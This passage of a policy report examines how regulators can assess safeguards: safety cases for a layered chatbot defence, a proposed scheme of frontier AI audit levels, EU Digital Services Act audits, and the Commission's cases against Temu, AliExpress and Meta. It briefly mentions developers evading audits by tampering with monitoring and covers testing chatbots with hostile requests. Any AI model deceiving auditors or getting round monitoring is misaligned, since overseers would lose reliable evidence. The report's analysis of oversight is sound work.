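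This is a fair reply, but testing whether controls operate isn't always enough. In Gujarat, the auditors' job was to take measurements, not just read documents, and they still misreported the results. A control can also operate as described and achieve very little. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, cite research finding that British sites with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Coglianese and Nash think the evidence as a whole links these systems with better environmental performance, though companies that adopt them voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with.

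An auditor should therefore also test whether a control works. For example, the auditor could start a dangerous conversation with the chatbot from an ordinary account, then check whether an alert reaches a staff member and how long that person takes to act. The developer couldn't prepare for this if it didn't know which conversation was the test.

### Safety cases

After testing a dozen controls, an auditor still needs to know whether together they make the system safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers use safety cases for other systems that could fail catastrophically, and Brundage and colleagues cite proposals to use them for AI.

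The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the developer with three layers of defence, the main claim might be that users get usable bomb-making instructions at most once in 800 million requests.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through all three layers | A map of all routes to the model, and logs from each | The map omits a platform that contractors use |
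| At most 1 request in 100,000 is for bomb-making instructions | A random sample of requests | Some users disguise what they want |
| Each layer misses at most 5% | 60 clean tests of each layer | Real requests are harder to recognise than the test requests |
| The layers fail independently | Tests of the whole system and a review of shared settings and data | The filters learned from the same examples |
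| Staff would notice if a layer stopped working | Unannounced drills | The same fault disables the alarm |

A safety case written before release would show what the developer believed and why, so after a failure the regulator could work out which claim was false and whether the developer should have known. If the developer had assumed without evidence that its layers of safeguards fail independently, the regulator could reasonably fault it for that even if the failure was bad luck.

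The main weakness is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. A long document can support each of its claims well and still omit an important one, so an auditor should spend more time looking for missing claims than confirming the ones that are there. The precise figure at the top of the case also depends on every assumption below it.

### Auditing frontier AI developers

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to campaign for external audits of leading AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reports that the institute raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

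*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with researchers from AVERI and many other organisations, is the institute's detailed proposal. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw adverse conclusions from the refusal. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance:

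| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
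| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of all models, any record or member of staff, and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

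Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon.

The level of an audit would affect whether auditors found a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor platforms. Level 1 auditors would probably miss it, because they examine one system and rely heavily on what the company says. Level 2 auditors would find it if they happened to sample those platforms. At level 3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it.

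But the levels describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, and that conclusion need not be about how often the system fails. In the proposal's example for level 1, auditors spend three weeks on a system and find no evidence that it can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". In the example for level 2, they reproduce the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Neither result shows how many harmful outputs reach users. An auditor could be sure that all three layers of the hypothetical developer's defences were running and still not know whether the system fails once in 800 million requests or once in 10 million. To find out, the auditor would have to test the layers together or measure outputs in some other way.

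An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and downgrade or withdraw the conclusion when one of them changes. A regulator investigating a failure needs to know whether the audit covered the version and settings in use at the time.

The proposal is weakest on who pays. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a fee that doesn't depend on the result is not enough, since an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. But they would still let the developer pay for audits below level 3, which include both kinds they recommend now. At level 2 they would rely on accreditation, disclosure of the terms, limits on how much an auditor earns from one client, and waiting periods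 for staff who move between auditor and company. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat also had certification and limits on repeat work, and its auditors still misreported. A regulator could assign the auditors and have someone else repeat part of their work without the technology that levels 3 and 4 require.

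## What have the independent audits under the Digital Services Act tested?

The largest platforms and search engines in the EU published their first independent audits under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024, and two more rounds have followed. The Act requires auditors to assess whether a company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". In the first round, most auditors checked that the company had procedures and largely let the company set the standard for effectiveness.

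### The audit rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each duty, with reasonable assurance whether the conclusion is positive or negative. A negative conclusion means high confidence that the company broke the rule, not just doubt that it complied. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

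Before starting work, the auditor sets audit criteria for judging each duty and a materiality threshold, which is how large a deviation must be to affect the conclusion. The auditor is supposed to define the criteria using information from the company, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself. If the company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the European Commission says in the recitals that the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Read literally, this lets a company pass by meeting its own poor benchmark.

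The regulation also sets a minimum amount of work:

- The auditor examines and tests the company's internal controls for every duty.
- It analyses information about whether the company complied with every duty, including information about algorithms.
- It tests compliance directly, for example by experiment, if it has reasonable doubts or thinks such tests are necessary.

Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own judgement, from outside indications such as Commission guidance, or from events during the audit.

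For Article 34, on risk assessment, the auditor must examine how the company identified each risk and judged its probability and severity, and whether it did so appropriately. The auditor also asks whether the company tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. For Article 35, on mitigation, the auditor must judge whether the company's measures meet the law's standard, partly by comparing how it dealt with each risk before and after introducing them.

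The regulation covers chatbots. According to its recitals, an auditor of a service built on a large language model should first assess the company's controls, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. Suggested tests for algorithms include independently reproducing the company's accuracy figures and attacking the system as a hostile user would.

### The first round

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) reports that every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion, although the services met more than 85% of the requirements on average. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the negative share lower, at 84%, apparently because it counts services without an overall opinion separately.

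These overall opinions provide little information, because one small breach is enough to make them negative. If an auditor checked 50 duties and each had an independent 5% chance of a negative conclusion, 92% of services would receive a negative overall opinion.

The conclusions on systemic risk were much more favourable. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 reports and found mostly positive conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, with or without comments. Only X received any negative conclusions. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion, meaning the auditor declined to reach a conclusion, because the Commission was already investigating them.

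A positive conclusion usually meant that the company had documented a process for assessing risks, linked the risks to measures, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. Albert points out that they did not say whether any particular launch should have had one, a judgment that would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact.

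Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found the same approach in EY's report on YouTube. EY inspected the thresholds and reasoning behind YouTube's scores for the probability and severity of each risk, but the report does not indicate that EY questioned them or made its own estimates.

The audit criteria often had little substance. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law and added "management's definition" of a vague term where one existed. Its contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. YouTube's audit report, which Google (2024) published, likewise has an attached list of "management's determinations of compliance" that includes the duties on systemic risk.

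This at least made some of the companies' benchmarks public, so a regulator can challenge them even if the auditor did not. Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours, and it acted against people for "frequently" posting plainly illegal content only after seven infringements in a year. Holznagel thought the second benchmark surprisingly lenient.

The accounting firms also gave no assurance on algorithms. EY expressed no opinion on their "design, operation, and monitoring" because, it wrote, algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel replies that this unreliability is a reason to test algorithms. An audit of an AI developer on these terms would exclude most of what matters, since the model and many of its filters are algorithms.

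### How the auditors tested

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The duties concerned users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. Using methods from financial auditing, the auditors inspected documents and settings, interviewed staff, watched procedures and sometimes repeated them.

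EY said it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube properly distinguished minors from adults, but published neither the method nor an accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted that Meta could be reasonably certain of a user's age if the user had stated it. KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, reporting that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommendation systems to determine whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the year.

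Solarova and colleagues suggest that platforms got worse results when their auditors were candid, because TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. That would discourage candour, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only four reports by two firms. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

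Tests of how platforms handled complaints were small too. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected one submission and found that the confirmation had arrived. One submission may be enough to test an automatic email, but it doesn't show whether Facebook makes good decisions about the reports. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send large numbers of reports and observe the results, as testers had done under an earlier German law.

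### Why the auditors held back

The auditors had some good reasons for caution. Nobody had settled what counts as good mitigation, so an auditor who failed a platform for inadequate mitigation would have had to set the standard as well as apply it. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) calls for benchmarks in each area of risk. EY reported the benchmarks that companies had set themselves for enforcing their terms fairly, but these were intentions and definitions rather than specific targets.

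The auditors can also say that the rules required them to start from the company's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean using compatible measurements, because otherwise auditors would be assessing compliance with the company's reading of the law instead of the law itself. That interpretation seems right given the rules' purpose, but their wording gives cautious auditors a defensible excuse for relying on the company's benchmarks.

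The disclaimers are harder to defend. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was investigating. Its stated reason was that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert believes that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

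Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps. The auditors can point to the rule that lets them explain why they could not reach reasonable assurance, but auditors never see all the evidence, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel would also treat the opening of an investigation as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would make direct tests mandatory for the duties the auditors skipped. The regulation's examples of such grounds do not include investigations, but the list is not exhaustive.

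The disclaimers also distort any overall count of conclusions. The Commission investigates where it suspects a breach, so leaving out the duties under investigation probably makes the platforms look more compliant than they are.

### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry group's advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its systemic-risk duties, but FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) still contains conclusions on those duties.

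X's assessment of illegal sales on the platform listed five risks and five controls. None of the controls related directly to a particular risk, yet X estimated, without explanation, that together they halved the risk. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, which it treated purely as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to assess the risks of leaving the posts up as well.

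X told FTI that it measured the effectiveness of its controls by how much prohibited content users reported after X's own systems had missed it. FTI found no other measure and concluded that X could not confirm that its safeguards were reducing risk as expected. A count of user reports has the same weakness as other incident counts.

FTI's work had weaknesses of its own. Its report listed sources of information where it should have set out audit criteria and a materiality threshold. FTI could not interview some of the staff it needed to test X's safeguards, and X had redacted some of the evidence. FTI reached a negative conclusion on mitigation because it could not establish that X knew how well its controls worked. This reasoning is persuasive if Article 35 requires a company to know that. But a lack of evidence that a control works does not prove that it doesn't, and the audit rules require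 reasonable assurance of a breach.

FTI was also lenient in places. Scott notes that FTI found X compliant on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view. FTI also passed X's advertising archive, though it commented that an average user would struggle to search it. The Commission later fined X for breaching transparency duties, and the published decision (European Commission (2026)) has a section on X's claim about the audit's conclusions, so a favourable audit can evidently become part of a company's defence.

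In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X refused to carry out the recommendations on FTI's two negative conclusions about systemic risk. X said the Commission might interpret the duties differently and that it would wait for the Commission's decision. X then hired another accounting firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) contains no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including most of those on systemic risk.

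| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider how algorithms, moderation and advertising affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the supporting documents (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion | Positive, with or without comments |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
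| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | Negative | Positive, with or without comments |

BDO said it lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons and criteria for the investigation. It gave X an overall opinion of "'Negative' (Qualified)", but added that without the ten gaps the result would have been "positive with comments". Like EY's contract with Meta, BDO's report left the company to interpret the law and choose the benchmarks.

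X may have improved between the two audits, so the better results on minors and documents do not prove that BDO was more lenient. The law also allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it. But X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold its views on the disputed duties. The experiment in Gujarat, where plants could also choose their auditors, showed how much this can affect what auditors report.

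### The later rounds

KPMG counted the conclusions on individual duties in 23 reports from the second round. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits itself, describes this as steady improvement. Some of the change may be improvement, but the percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. FTI's two negative conclusions on X's handling of systemic risk therefore dropped out of the figures, although no auditor found that X had fixed the problems.

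KPMG found that companies' frameworks for assessing risk had matured, but that subjective interpretation, gaps in documentation and Commission investigations still limited what auditors could conclude. Auditors also tested compliance in different ways. Zalando's auditors, for example, never considered its internal controls enough to support a conclusion, so they always examined compliance more directly.

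By the third round, in late 2026, companies had official guidance on at least one risk, because the Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compared their practices with those guidelines. Companies also treated generative AI as part of many risks instead of a separate emerging threat. Google added risks about people using AI when thinking about suicide and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Some reports had not yet been published.

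FTI again disagreed with a company on substance. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The guidelines presumably made this easier, but FTI had already failed X over age checks in 2024, before the guidelines existed. A lack of benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the other auditors' restraint.

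ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit. A service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, and the auditor must finish the audit within a year of that start. Since ChatGPT was designated in August 2026, its first report should be due around the end of 2027.

### What could a regulator have learned about a rare failure?

None of the published conclusions described here gives a failure rate for a defined class of severe harm, and the auditors' methods could not have produced one. BDO warned that a company identifies systemic risks from known risks and expert judgement, so its assessment may miss unprecedented events. A one-time check can also miss a brief fault. The faulty GPT-4o update was in use for less than a week, so a check on a random day that year would have had less than a 2% chance of falling in that period.

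A positive conclusion on Article 34 or 35 should therefore barely change a regulator's view after a failure. Suppose auditors would give a positive conclusion to 95% of companies with adequate safeguards and 85% of those with inadequate ones. (These figures are invented, but nearly all the first-round conclusions on systemic risk were positive.) If the regulator thought there was a 10% chance that a company's safeguards were inadequate, a positive conclusion would lower that estimate only to 9%, while a negative one would raise it to 25%.

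The details behind an audit's conclusion can be more useful than the conclusion itself. FTI asked X several times for the documents supporting its risk assessments and did not receive them. That finding would have mattered if a severe failure had followed, because X might have had no record of its reasoning. It would also have been useful to know that X had halved a risk without explaining why, though neither finding shows how often X's safeguards failed.

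The audits also led companies to fix ordinary problems. Broughton Micova reports that LinkedIn promised to give users better information about removed content and make it easier to complain, while Meta added missing accuracy figures to its transparency reports. These fixes are useful, but they probably do little to prevent a failure that happens once in a billion requests.

### Proposed changes

Holznagel wants auditors to stop skipping duties that are under investigation, to explain what they think the law requires, and to judge whether companies have found the right risks and taken suitable measures. Auditors might then disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel sees that as a useful way to work out a standard. The Commission could support voluntary auditing standards or revise the regulation. It could also treat a poor audit as a breach of Article 37 by the company, or question the auditor's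 qualifications.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithms respond. For example, an auditor could create accounts that behave like those of minors and check which advertisements they receive. Such simulations would have tested several claims that auditors accepted based on documents, and the method would suit chatbots well. But 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for conversations of that kind.

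Broughton Micova's benchmarks would help in deciding what failure rate is acceptable. Broughton Micova argues that targets for preventing exposure to terrorist content need to be balanced with targets for protecting fundamental rights. Otherwise, a platform could meet the exposure targets by removing too much content.

These proposals would still let a company replace a critical auditor with one it expects to be more cautious. Solarova and colleagues note that critics have paid little attention to alternatives such as rotating audit firms or creating publicly funded audit bodies. Rotation alone would not have prevented X's switch to BDO, because X would still have chosen the next firm, and it might have required a switch.

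## On what evidence has the European Commission found safeguards inadequate?

In 2026 the European Commission fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for breaching their systemic-risk duties, and it provisionally found that Meta had breached the same duties. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram had declined to judge compliance with these duties while the Commission was investigating, so the Commission had no audit conclusions on compliance to rely on.

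Some of the Commission's findings are final and others are preliminary. In preliminary findings, the Commission sets out its case, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before any decision.

| Company | Duty | Stage | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Assessing risks | Final (28 May 2026), under appeal | €200 million |
| Temu | Reducing risks | Preliminary (17 November 2026) | None so far |
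| AliExpress | Assessing and reducing risks | Final (20 July 2026), company plans to appeal | €550 million |
| Meta | Assessing and reducing risks | Preliminary (3 December 2026) | None so far |

### Temu and the test purchases

The fine against Temu concerns Article 34, the duty to assess risks diligently. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to properly assess how its recommendation systems, and the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal products.

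A careful reader could find the first and third faults in the document itself, but the Commission needed evidence about the products to establish the second. It had an independent organisation do mystery shopping, buying goods as an ordinary customer would and then testing them. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, because they contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* adds that some chargers overheated and caught fire. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

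The Commission's announcement does not give the number of products, the exact percentages or the way the tester chose what to buy. A separate test by consumer groups gives some idea of how few purchases are necessary. Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025) reports laboratory results for 81 randomly chosen Temu products:

| Category | Products tested | Non-compliant | High-severity failures |
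|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | 27 | 26 | 8 |
| USB chargers | 27 | 26 | 5 |
| Jewellery | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the chargers' non-compliance rate runs from 81% to 99.9%. If only half of Temu's chargers were non-compliant, the chance of at least 26 failures in 27 would be about 1 in 5 million. But most of these failures were of medium severity, such as a plug that broke in a drop test. For high-severity electrical faults, the interval runs from 6% to 38%. None of the tested jewellery failed, but this is weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three up to about 11% of Temu's jewellery could have failed the same tests.

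The Commission's tester may have bought products that looked suspicious, and customs officers probably inspect suspicious parcels first. Either would make illegal products seem more common than they are. But the selection would have to be extreme for illegal products to be rare. If the tester bought only from the most suspicious tenth of chargers, nearly all of those failed, and every other charger on the site was safe, nearly 10% of all chargers would still be unsafe.

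Temu's case shows that sampling outcomes can reveal errors in a company's risk assessment, and a few dozen purchases can be enough. An auditor could have confirmed that Temu had a method for assessing risks, followed it and filed the results, without discovering that its estimate was wrong.

An inaccurate estimate does not by itself prove that Temu's safeguards were poor. A Commission official quoted by Politis said the case was not about "100 or 200 illegal products" but about whether Temu had the mechanisms to detect and prevent them. That describes the wider investigation better than the May decision, which penalises Temu for its risk assessment and leaves the mitigation measures for later.

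Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Later improvements may be a reason for a smaller fine, but they don't show that the 2024 assessment was adequate when Temu made it. Two Temu companies have appealed, according to Tar and Crofts (2026) in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*. Temu also had to submit a plan for fixing its risk assessment, and the Commission backed the plan on 26 October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

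Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* addressed the mitigation measures themselves, describing ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details. Temu requires safety test reports for only a very small share of products, and often doesn't check those reports. It has often failed to follow up the results of its own spot checks. Its inspections and human moderators haven't kept pace with the number of listings. Traders can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends a store, and can then keep selling through their other stores.

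According to a finding the Commission has not yet confirmed, Temu itself had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not give them priority for physical checks. If confirmed, this would be especially damaging because Temu could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

### AliExpress and the goods that stayed on sale

Of these cases, only the AliExpress case has so far led to a final decision on both assessment and mitigation. The Commission found that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products, and that it had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked. According to the Cyprus Mail, the company had not sufficiently considered the gap between the number of moderators and the volume of content.

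AliExpress had also relied on a single quantitative measure of its moderation. The Commission found that this measure did not properly show whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing in a similar form. Suppose a marketplace counts only the illegal listings it removes. A million removals could be 99% of all the illegal listings or 10% of them. The count would also rise if traders relisted the same product after every removal.

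The Commission again used its own tests, which showed that large numbers of illegal products were still in circulation and that AliExpress's systems had recommended or advertised many of them to customers before removal. Without published sample sizes, outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this evidence is.

The findings on mitigation depend less on sampling. The Cyprus Mail reports four main problems:

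- Counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for several weeks after AliExpress had identified them.
- Shops continued to operate after AliExpress had penalised them for selling illegal products.
- Traders deliberately listed products in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them.
- AliExpress required traders to have a brand's authorisation, but the system was understaffed and traders could get round it.

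The first two seem the most convincing, because they concern failures that AliExpress already knew about. Leaving a dangerous toy on sale for weeks after finding it is poor practice, however many other illegal products AliExpress missed. A defender could say that any large company is sometimes slow. Whether that defence holds depends on how many products stayed up, and for how long, compared with the rest, and the published accounts don't include those figures.

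AliExpress replied that it had invested substantial resources in risk assessment and product safety. *'It is a failure by AliExpress'* (Corder, 2026) quotes the company's objection to a "disproportionate fine" that did not adequately reflect its existing framework and its improvements. The company plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). The Commission lowered the fine because the Digital Services Act was new, but did not accept that newness as a defence.

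AliExpress had until 20 October to submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, then has a month to give a non-binding opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. If everyone kept to the timetable, the decision would be due around 20 December. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that when X submitted a plan after an earlier fine, the Board worried that some measures were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after further clarification.

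### "Scale is not an excuse"

The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, on AliExpress: "Scale is not an excuse; risks must be identified and addressed systematically". She also said that illegal products are "not an unavoidable cost of shopping online".

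One way a company can appeal to its scale is to say that it has too many listings or requests to check properly. Virkkunen's reply is persuasive, because a company that chooses to grow can be expected to expand its safeguards too. The findings on AliExpress's moderators fit this view.

A company can instead argue that even a very low failure rate will produce some failures across billions of requests. This is true, and a regulator who rejected it would be holding the company liable for every harmful output. Virkkunen's words are a political statement and don't settle how the Commission would treat this argument. The official's remark about "100 or 200 illegal products" suggests that the Commission does not regard the number of failures alone as a breach.

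Safeguards can be judged partly by how likely each user is to encounter a failure. The Commission said that consumers were "very likely to encounter illegal items on Temu". If 1% of a marketplace's products are illegal, someone who looks at 100 randomly chosen products has a 63% chance of seeing at least one illegal product, however many other customers there are. A person who sends ten typical requests a day to the inadequate system in the running example has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of receiving a severe output in a year, compared with about 1 in 270,000 for the adequate system. Neither chance is close to "very likely", but a harm that spreads beyond the user, such as a bombing, matters even if very few users ever receive instructions for one.

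### Meta and the risk that did not change

The case against Meta concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers both duties. On assessment, the Commission's provisional view is that Meta did not properly analyse how severe and probable the risk was. For example, the Commission thinks Meta paid too little attention to advertisements that use AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as if public figures made money from an investment.

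On mitigation, the Commission believes that Meta failed to learn from experience. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments, but did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically. Users who recognised a scam also lacked adequate tools to report it.

The four assessments are good evidence of what Meta knew. Watolla (2026) notes in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Meta's own 2024 assessments added a risk category called "Deceptive and Misleading", which includes attempts to defraud users.

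They are weaker evidence that Meta's measures did not work. Scammers change their methods, so a company might have to improve its defences every year just to keep the risk the same. A broad risk rating can also stay the same while the underlying rate doubles or halves. The Commission's point about fake accounts is stronger because it concerns a specific weakness that Meta had time to fix.

The Commission also says that millions of scam advertisements produced billions of impressions (times an advertisement was shown to someone). The total harm could therefore be large, but these figures don't give a failure rate. A billion scam impressions would be 1 in 100 if Meta's advertisements had 100 billion impressions in the same period, and 1 in 1,000 if they had a trillion. At either rate, a random sample of 3,000 impressions would probably contain at least one scam.

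The evidence includes Meta's replies to the Commission, public material from outsiders, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Meta can now examine the file and reply in writing. The Commission has suggested remedies, including verifying advertisers' identities, training reviewers and sharing warning signs with banks.

### The Commission's working test

The Commission has not published a formal test of adequacy in these cases, but it keeps asking much the same things. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that platforms must be able to support their assessments and measures with "robust evidence and meaningful metrics". More fully, the Commission seems to want to know:

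- Does the company have evidence about its own service, including how its design could make the harm worse?
- Has it measured whether its safeguards work, using a measure that would show if they didn't?
- Does it have enough staff and other resources for the amount of material it handles?
- When it learns of a failure, does it fix the problem and check for similar ones?

A company could do badly on one of these and still have adequate safeguards overall, and the announcements don't show how much each one counts. The courts may also disagree with the Commission. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports, over a fine for breaching transparency duties. Temu's appeal is more relevant here because it concerns the duty to assess systemic risks.

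### Risk scores with no common scale

The second question is difficult to apply because companies measure risk in different ways. Watolla compared the risk assessments of several social media platforms. To rate severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. Google used no scale. The platforms also based their scores on different factors. TikTok's probability score, for example, included how often a problem had occurred before, while Meta and Snapchat considered only likelihood.

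Most platforms score each risk before and after their safeguards. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 and hate speech in tier 4 before safeguards, and both in tier 2 after them. It put breaches of intellectual property in tier 2 both before and after. Unless each tier corresponds to a measured rate of harm, nobody can tell from these scores how much the safeguards achieved, or whether Facebook's tier 2 is better or worse than the "low" remaining risk that Pinterest reported for illegal content.

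The European Board for Digital Services could help with this. Under Article 35 it must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. Watolla complains that the first report, from 2025, mostly summarises what platforms and civil society groups had already published. It lists mitigation measures without evaluating whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, and it does not compare the platforms' methods. The non-profit legal group ECNL (2026) similarly criticises companies' risk assessments for lacking relevant metrics, data and evidence.

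The European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted its second report on 1 July. According to Jahangir, the report lists illegal products on marketplaces among the most persistent risks and describes sellers who change their listings or return under new identities. It also says that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed. The Temu case fits that pattern, since the European consumer organisation BEUC complained about Temu in May 2024, five months before the Commission opened formal proceedings.

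As a simple common scale, platforms could report the estimated number of harmful items per million items that users see, with a confidence interval and the sample size. This would work well for scams and unsafe chargers, but not for very rare harms.

### Could the same evidence expose a one-in-a-billion failure?

The failures on Temu were common enough to show up in small samples, such as one of 27 chargers. If a tester sent 27 typical requests to the inadequate system in the running example, the chance of seeing a severe output would be about 1 in 370,000. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from this form of mystery shopping about whether an AI model's severe failures were rare enough.

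Testing a chatbot with deliberately dangerous requests would reveal more, as in the earlier example of three layers of defence, but only if the requests resembled those of real users. A chatbot's answer depends heavily on how the user asks, whereas a charger bought on Temu is much the same for every customer.

The demand for evidence about a company's own service applies easily to AI developers. Under the reasoning in the Temu decision, a developer could breach Article 34 by estimating its failure rate from an industry benchmark without ever testing its own filters, even if the model later turned out to be very safe. The Commission's concern with influencers may also apply. Catalina Goanta, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed, argues that a marketplace must show that it controls the consequences of its operations even when they extend to other systems. For an AI developer, those systems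 would include other companies' products that run on its model.

Resources are also easy to check before a failure. Suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day and its monitoring flags one in 10,000 for human review, or 100,000 a day. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 208 people working eight-hour days. A developer with 20 reviewers would leave about 90% of the flags unread. This would be good evidence of a weak safeguard, but it would not show how often the system fails, because nearly all the unread flags might be false alarms.

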